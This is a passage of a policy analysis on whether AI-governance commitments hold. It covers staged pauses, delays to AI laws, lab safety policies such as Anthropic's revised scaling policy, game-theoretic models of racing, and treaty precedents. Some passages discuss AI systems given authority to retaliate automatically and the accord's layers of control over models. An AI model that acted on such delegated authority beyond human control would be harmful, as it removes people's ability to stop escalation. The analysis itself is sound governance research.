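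Staged renegotiation can set off a race before each renewal date. To calculate a country's possible gain from racing with Forethought's formula (own illustration), suppose the countries always divide the surplus equally. If they have equal chances of winning when they renegotiate, each gets 5,000 units, but a country that has raised its chance to 90 percent by then gets 6,989. A country that expects its rival to start racing early will want to start even earlier.

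The countries could reduce this incentive by agreeing on the next stage long before the current one ends, while they still don't know who will be ahead when it starts. But that brings back the risk of signing before they understand the stakes.

Short stages reduce the benefit of cheating. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up gains little by cheating during an 11-month pause, because the leader will restart first. The countries could therefore preserve the lead without detecting every breach. But if they began another pause right after the first year, it would have to be shorter than 8.6 months to offer the same protection. The stages would keep getting shorter, and the countries would have another chance to race before each renewal.

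Forethought also suggests that countries could use AI systems to bind themselves. A country could give a system the authority to retaliate against any breach, even if its leaders would then prefer to back down. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system served a similar purpose for nuclear retaliation, but an AI system could match its response to the size of the breach. A country could also install a system that would damage the country's own facilities if it broke the agreement.

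Automatic retaliation would make the threat credible in Gan's more dangerous scenario, where the leader would rather lose than restart. But if it failed to deter a breach, or reacted to a false alarm, it would start the race that everyone wanted to avoid. The other country would also need to confirm that the system worked as promised, and Forethought admits that this could be as hard as detecting the breach. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change what a state does when it believes its survival is at stake.

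The two countries could build a joint force, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to punish either of them, instead of binding themselves separately. Whoever captured such a force could dominate both countries, which has always been a problem with proposals for a world police. Forethought thinks jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check, but nobody has demonstrated this at close to the scale required.

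The countries could also develop the most advanced AI together, as Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025, so that neither could pull ahead using a system the other lacked. Forethought compares this kind of merging to the European Union, whose members gradually combined their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. They took decades to become so dependent on each other, but in Gan's example, two rivals that pause AI development have less than two years before their agreement becomes too expensive to enforce.

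## What has happened to AI laws between adoption and application?

Legislators in the European Union and Colorado have postponed or replaced demanding AI duties before they applied. Each lag in the table is measured from the date of signature and rounded to the nearest month.

| Law and duty | Adopted | Original application date | Present application date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | June 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | 8 |
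| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 14 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 26, now 42 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | June 2024 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 38, now 50 |
| EU ban on AI-made sexual abuse images | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 5 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Never (repealed) | 20, then 25 |
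| Colorado SB 26-189 (its replacement) | May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 8 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 12 |
| Illinois SB 315: outside audits | July 2026 | 2028 | 2028 | At least 17 |

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about seven weeks after it was signed. The lag from that day to application grew from 24 to 40 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 36 to 48 months for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

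### How the EU moved its own deadline

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached an informal deal on the AI Act in December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The original Article 113 staggered the start, with bans on the most harmful practices applying first, then duties for developers of general-purpose models, then most of the rest in August 2026.

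The high-risk duties depend on technical standards that tell developers how to comply. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that the committee writing the standards had indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after most of the duties were due to start. Some national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law.

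In November 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested tying the start of the duties to its own confirmation that standards or similar tools were available. The duties would have started six months after that confirmation for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for AI in products (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Without it, they would have started in December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. If the Commission had given that confirmation in December 2026, the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied from June 2027 (own calculation).

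Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept the two latest dates. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for those dates. Other business groups wanted the start date to depend on the standards, and two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place.

Fixed dates bring back the original problem if the standards are late again. The legislators evidently saw this risk, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, calls on the Commission to have its support measures ready in time to avoid further delays. The Commission's guidelines on AI in products are due by August 2027, a year before the duties for such AI apply.

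Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The Council of the European Union (2026) followed on 29 June. The new dates entered into force on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone duties would have started, which spared companies that had counted on a postponement and prepared nothing.

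The legislators' official reason for acting was that late standards, late guidance and missing national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) also cites sustained pressure from industry. Critics put more weight on that pressure. Niestadt reports that the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called the whole proposal "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, but it estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. That estimate leaves out any harm to people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan during the delay.

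Both accounts fit the record. The missing standards explain why legislators wanted some delay, but not why they gave up a trigger that could have started the duties earlier. The wish for predictable dates might explain that, and so might lobbying.

The postponement also widens a lasting exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that a developer that sells even one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Developers of stand-alone systems therefore have 16 more months to bring products under the exemption. Truck buyers used a similar exemption when they rushed to buy before the American pollution standards took effect, but it may matter less for AI, because a developer that keeps improving its system will probably lose it. Systems intended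 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

EU legislators could still move quickly when they agreed on the harm. The same amendments ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, and that ban began to apply less than five months after signature. The amendments also weakened a rule that had started on time. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

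### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. It would have required developers and users of AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 only after publicly asking legislators to revisit it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). He wanted to use the time before the law took effect to rewrite it.

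Colorado legislators could not agree on changes to the state's AI Act in their regular 2025 session. Governor Polis called a special session in August, but they failed again, so they postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was worried about high costs for businesses and for state and local governments. Lawyers at Reed Smith, quoted in HR Dive (2025), pointed out that the delay gave legislators another chance to amend the law in 2026.

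That autumn, Polis set up a working group to break the deadlock. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old law would have applied. Legislators were able to move quickly because the working group had already drafted most of the replacement.

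The replacement, SB 26-189, removes the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer a way to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removes many important safety and testing requirements.

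Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) cites scrutiny from both the governor and the federal government. The governor's objections came first, before the lag began, but it is hard to say which pressure mattered most.

The new law still applies from 1 January 2027, but public comment on the state's detailed rules closed only on 26 October, 67 days earlier. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups used the comment process to object to the tight schedule. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) also reports that a court order, requested by both sides in the lawsuit, bars the state's attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period. Companies must therefore comply from January, though possibly no one can penalise them until later.

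### Three laws for a handful of developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the few companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, only three months after its adoption. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the final version applies from January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

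Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and, from 2028, undergo yearly independent audits (*Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*, National Law Review). The longer lag for audits makes practical sense because auditors need training first, while a company can write down its safety plan within months, especially if it has already published one voluntarily. The drawback is that AI may become much more capable in the meantime. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 19-fold in the 17 months before the audits start (own calculation).

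### Overriding state laws before they start

Congress can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption. An early proposal would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that by March 2026, supporters had twice failed to attach pre-emption to unrelated bills.

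President Trump tried another route in December 2025 with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

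Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then offered Congress a compromise. Their draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development and required federal audits and safety plans for the largest developers. Both the freeze and the federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the Illinois law.

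Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Sixteen days later, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. She and her co-sponsor had made their deal when neither knew which party would control the next House, and she changed the terms once her party had won. A bargain made under uncertainty might be expected to unravel this way, but Trahan may instead have been responding to voters, since more than half of those in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

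Congress had not passed any version by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected at a panel even to a temporary freeze, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Opponents of state laws also have a reason to hurry. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom argues that pre-emption becomes harder as states adopt more laws that differ from each other.

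### What did people do with the time?

Companies could prepare during the lags, but those that prepared early for Colorado's law gained little from it. Some had built their programmes around impact assessments that no Colorado law will now require. The new law also drops the legal defence that the 2024 law would have given companies that followed a recognised risk framework and fixed the violations they found. Jones Walker points out that such a programme is still sound management, but after this experience a company may wait longer before it prepares for the next law.

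The Commission had estimated that the AI Act would cost a company at most €10,000, but later accepted that several costs could be higher. EU governments also learned how long standards take to write. Legislators learned much less about whether the high-risk duties protect anybody, because no company had to follow them yet. An early trial with a few types of system might have answered that question, which waiting could not.

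Business representatives lobbied the Commission to revise the timetable for high-risk systems, while citizens and non-governmental organisations disputed the need for a revision. According to Niestadt, small companies asked for guidance and simpler procedures more than for changes to the law, which suggests that many were willing to comply but didn't know how.

### Was there a veil when legislators voted?

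The laws for advanced developers leave little doubt about which companies they will burden. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest AI companies know they will be above such a threshold, no matter which is ahead that year, and all would have the same duties. A longer lag would therefore hardly change what they expect to pay.

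Smaller companies had more to be unsure about, including whether their products would count as high-risk. Many business groups asked for more time, whereas uncertainty acting as a veil should have made them more willing to accept the rules. They behaved more like the voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's example, who reject a reform because they cannot tell whether it will harm them.

Polis also doesn't look like someone behind a veil, since he listed his objections when he signed. The lags in Colorado and the EU seem to have mainly given people time to prepare and keep arguing. But this is a weak test of the theory, because legislators mostly write AI laws for other people, while Aster and Boreal would be binding themselves. Public statements also reveal only part of what either group privately expected.

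### Do long lags cause postponements?

Legislators postponed or replaced every duty in the table whose original lag was 20 months or more, and none whose lag was shorter. But there are too few cases, with too many possible causes, to show that a long lag causes postponement. The two EU postponements came from a single decision, so there are effectively only two cases. Both laws cover thousands of companies in many industries, and the political climate changed for both as the EU began to cut regulation and the Trump administration turned against state AI laws. Legislators may also choose long lags for rules they already expect to be difficult.

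The length of the lag probably still has some effect, because a longer lag gives opponents more time. If every law had a 2 percent chance of postponement each month until it applied, the total chance would be 6 percent over 3 months, 33 percent over 20 months and 54 percent over 38 months (own illustration). In practice the monthly risk varies with when legislators meet, and California's three months fell between two legislative sessions. The risk also seems to rise as the deadline approaches, given how late both the EU and Colorado acted.

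The Illinois audits will make a better comparison because they have a long lag but apply to only a few companies. If they start in 2028 as planned, a long lag alone is evidently not enough to stop a rule from taking effect. If legislators postpone them, it will be harder to attribute what happened to the EU and Colorado laws to the breadth of those laws.

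## Have AI companies kept commitments made before they knew where they would stand?

AI companies have also made promises about their own conduct, some years before anyone could know which company would be ahead. In most of these cases, unlike that of Aster and Boreal, the company made its promise alone, was guaranteed nothing in return and could still rewrite the promise itself.

### Promises about a distant success

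In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The company would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

This promise is less demanding than a duty on the leader, because OpenAI would have to give up only when it had probably lost already. OpenAI also judges whether a rival is careful enough and how close that rival is to success, so it could almost always argue that no rival had met the condition.

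In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they omit the promise to step aside and acknowledge that OpenAI is now "a much larger force in the world". heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also describes a greater emphasis on economic benefits since 2018. The old promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company has not clearly withdrawn it, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

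The Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, also relies on companies committing early. An AI company would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, and would make that promise while such profits are still unlikely and the promise is cheap. Suppose (own illustration) that a company has a one-in-1,000 chance of earning an extra $1 trillion and promises to give away half, at an expected cost of $500 million. If the chance later rises to one in ten, the expected cost rises to $50 billion, and the company has much more reason to look for a way out. The promise therefore needs to be a contract that a court can enforce.

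### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

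Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had similar frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris summit, xAI's first version was only a draft, and some signatories published nothing by the deadline. The deadline was an easy test, because writing a framework takes little work and anyone can see whether it exists. A company finds out how much its framework restricts it only when a model reaches one of the framework's limits.

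### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. When a model reached a set capability, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the company had to apply a stricter level of safeguards. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined.

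Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model needed third-level safeguards that the company could not provide immediately, the company would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

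Anthropic reached this stage in May 2025, when it could no longer show that its newest models fell below the biological weapons threshold. It applied the third-level safeguards, which Anthropic (2026) reports it could do alone and at a reasonable cost.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general duty to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding protections, such as security against the best-equipped governments, into its recommendations for the industry.

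Anthropic replaced the old duty with a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, to let outsiders review it. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

### Changed position, competition or new information?

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which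 concluded that the strongest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

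Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he was mainly correcting design flaws, not responding to a new danger or fresh disappointment about regulation. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then probably have required protection against thieves backed by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for the company to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting its work almost as severely. He thought that would be a mistake unless the rest of the industry did something similar, which he considered implausible.

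Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. One commenter on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that. Another commenter pointed out that the company's leaders stand to become very rich when it goes public. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that his own earlier writing discussed exceptions, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

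Anthropic's change in competitive position only partly explains the revision. Anthropic was among the leaders by early 2026, so it had more to lose from a pause than in 2023. But it kept a duty to delay when it has a clear lead, which a company trying to escape a rule because it had pulled ahead would be unlikely to do.

Competition explains what Anthropic dropped but not the timing, because rivals were already racing in 2023 and the 2025 policy already allowed for lower safeguards if one of them behaved recklessly. New information explains the timing better, since Anthropic was finding out how difficult the next level would be. But Anthropic could have responded to that information without giving up the pause, by making the higher levels easier to meet. It rejected that option because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

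The most convincing explanation combines the two. Anthropic kept its promise while the burden was reasonable, then changed it 29 months after adoption. It had learned that the next stage would be extremely burdensome shortly before that stage might have applied, and it was unwilling to take on the burden alone. Legislators in the EU and Colorado also acted when a burdensome duty was approaching. However, Anthropic's change was one company's decision, and most of the evidence about its motives comes from people who had a stake in that decision.

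### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

METR, which helped design these policies, suggested in 2023 that developers include an exception in case cautious companies slowed down while reckless ones did not. Anthropic has since made its own exception much broader.

| Policy | When the developer may go ahead without the full safeguards | What it must do then |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Other developers' progress is unacceptably dangerous, and it has tried every other way to stop them | Admit to staff, its board and governments that its own work is no longer safe |
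| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and creates a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It has no clear lead, and at least one rival near the front cannot make a strong case for safety | Publish its reasoning, and get its board's approval if the argument depends heavily on rivals' risks |

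OpenAI adopted a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The company can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than that developer.

In 2025, Anthropic's duty to delay applied unless a rival behaved badly. Since 2026, it has applied only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk. Each condition is hard to meet. The leading model has changed every few weeks or months, so a clear lead would be unusual. If five rivals each had an 80 percent chance of making a strong case for safety, the chance that all five would do so would be 33 percent (own illustration, assuming the chances are independent).

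The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps these conditions. It also includes a statement, added in April, that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic can honour that statement by considering a pause and deciding against it.

### What "we will if they will" can solve

A conditional commitment removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. Suppose two companies, Aster and Boreal, face the same payoffs as the two countries in Gan's model of a pause (own illustration). Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses alone. If Aster promised to pause unconditionally, Boreal would race and Aster would get 0.6. But Aster can safely promise to pause if Boreal makes the same promise. It gets 2.5 if Boreal accepts, and if Boreal refuses, both race and Aster gets 1.0, the same as if it had promised nothing.

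Aster's promise takes effect when Boreal makes one too, whereas Anthropic's second condition requires rivals to have already demonstrated their safety. If every lab adopted only that condition, they could all keep their promises while doing nothing, because each would be waiting for the others' evidence.

Even a well-worded condition does not solve the commitment problem, because either company could get a payoff of 3.2 by secretly racing while the other paused. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies developers that hold back until one discovers that the other has started racing. The threat of a race can keep both holding back, but if discovery takes any time, racing from the start is also an equilibrium.

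How quickly Aster and Boreal must discover a breach depends on how patient they are. Suppose they receive these payoffs every month and race permanently once a breach is discovered (own illustration). At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, a developer gains from cheating only if it stays secret for more than about 11 months. At 0.8, about five months is enough. Developers can shorten the time a breach stays secret by disclosing what their unreleased models can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that such disclosure makes restraint easier to sustain.

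### Does it help if one lab slows down alone?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one lab with a rule for the whole industry. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three own.

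Finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. Of this, 0.25 comes from receiving the money sooner and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. Let V be the reduction in hazard, a measure of risk that adds up over time, if all three labs took a month longer. One lab that slows alone achieves only a third of this, so it slows only if

V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%

V must therefore be at least about 8.3 percent. If a common rule slowed all three together, none would lose ground to the others, and an extra month would be worthwhile as long as V was at least 0.25 percent.

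In Gan's main example, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The best common rule would lengthen this transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

| Share of computing power that the restrained lab spends on capability research | Rivals' response | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three must |
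|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that limits itself alone achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. A joint pledge to slow down would not hold without enforcement, because at the slow pace V is far below 8.3 percent and each lab would gain by speeding up again.

These results only partly support Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause. In Gan's example, a lab that holds back alone still makes the world safer, because its own models become less dangerous and its rivals slow down somewhat. Anthropic worries that holding back alone could make the world less safe. Gan's model leaves out the influence and safety research that a careful lab might lose by falling behind. Rivals can also respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is worth less than three times what each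 lab would keep without it.

The numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on how risky the race is assumed to be. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points if a race carries a 75 percent risk, but by 21 points if it carries a 25 percent risk. Labs in Gan's model also choose one pace for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks a pledge, and the model cannot be used to test whether a conditional pledge would hold.

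### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This was the easiest of the three steps to take early, because a company can let an evaluator in without falling behind. The two companies left the harder step of slowing down to a future agreement.

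On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
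4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord could make development safer without slowing the race. If audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk in the main example would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would respond by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and without that response the risk would fall further. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

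The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so outsiders may be unable to tell which of the four layers existed by December 2026. Anthropic's policy is easier to follow because the company logs changes to it publicly. Anthropic published its first risk report in February. In April, it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising the complete reports to all regular staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

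### When rivals agree to slow down together

Competition law makes it harder for companies to move from separate pledges to a joint limit. Courts are very suspicious of agreements between rivals to fix prices or restrict output, and a deal to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict output. Customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies might face less pressure to compete.

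American law allows some cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that courts judge qualifying joint research and work on technical standards under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared safety test would probably be easier to defend under that rule than a shared speed limit. Even the accord carries some risk, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

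Gan finds that labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately, because none could then get ahead. But in practice labs release findings late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their four layers into law. That would make the audits compulsory, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

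## When would international AI agreements be signed, and when would they start?

No treaty yet limits how capable AI may become. Older treaties on other subjects have handled the years between signing and application in several ways.

| Treaty | Adopted or signed | Took effect | Time clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | 1961 | After 30 years in force, leading members could call a review conference | None did when the date came, and in 1991 members agreed to ban mining |
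| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1970 | After 25 years, members had to decide whether to extend it | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
| Deep-seabed mining rules | 1982 | 1994 | The rules would start a year after the 60th ratification | Governments rewrote them four months before they started |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1987 | 1989 | Developing countries could wait ten more years | Members tightened the limits several times |
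| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Not yet | 44 named countries must all ratify | Several of them have not |

The Antarctic Treaty set aside a dispute over who owned the continent. Its review clause reassured countries that they were not giving anything up permanently, and none of them needed to use it.

Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries had to start cutting their use of ozone-destroying chemicals in 1989. Developing countries that used little of them could wait, which did limited harm because the largest users had already started. Members could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, without asking every parliament to ratify again. They had planned to halve their use of the main chemicals by 1998, but by 1992 they had agreed that richer countries would stop producing them by 1996.

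The seabed rules, which limited how much companies could mine and required them to share technology with poorer countries, had a much worse start. The United States and other industrial countries refused to join because they had no veil of uncertainty: they knew their own companies would do most of the mining. Over the next twelve years, metal prices fell and large-scale mining began to look distant. In July 1994, governments removed the mining limits and the compulsory sharing of technology. The long lag gave them time to repair the treaty, but they did so largely on the objectors' terms, and the United States still did not ratify it.

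Any one of the 44 named countries can stop the test-ban treaty from taking effect. The United States Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon in the 25 years after 1998. The signatures and separate national promises may have restrained the others, but inspectors cannot visit suspected test sites under the treaty until it takes effect.

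### Why make an agreement temporary?

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models governments that gain from cooperating but learn how an agreement divides the gains only through experience. A permanent agreement could leave one of them stuck with a poor share. A short one lets them correct the division later, but every renegotiation takes time and resources.

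Suppose (our illustration) that a cap on computing power is worth 10 a month to Aster and Boreal together. One company will get 8 and the other 2, and each is equally likely to get the larger share. If each company values a gain at its square root, this gamble is worth the same to each as a certain 4.5 a month, compared with 5 from an equal split. If renegotiating to an equal split costs each company 6, it is worthwhile only if the cap will last at least another 12 months. With a 9 to 1 split, the gamble is worth the same as only 4 a month, so 6 months is enough. Greater uncertainty about the division therefore favours a shorter first term for the agreement.

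Koremenos finds that noise, meaning changes unrelated to the agreement, has the opposite effect. If Boreal loses customers under the cap, it may be hard to tell whether the cap or a bad product is to blame. The less the parties can learn from experience, the less they gain from renegotiating. AI markets change so quickly that noise could be a serious problem for an agreement with a one-year term.

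Koremenos applies the model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two superpowers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but some countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, were wary of a permanent commitment. The 25-year term let them see how the treaty worked before deciding whether to commit permanently. One case can't show how often governments reason this way. It does illustrate how a fixed term differs from an ordinary review, because members had to decide in 1995 whether to continue the treaty, while in a review a country that likes the existing rules can refuse to change them.

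### Two timetables for AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* recommends the scenario rather than predicting it. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

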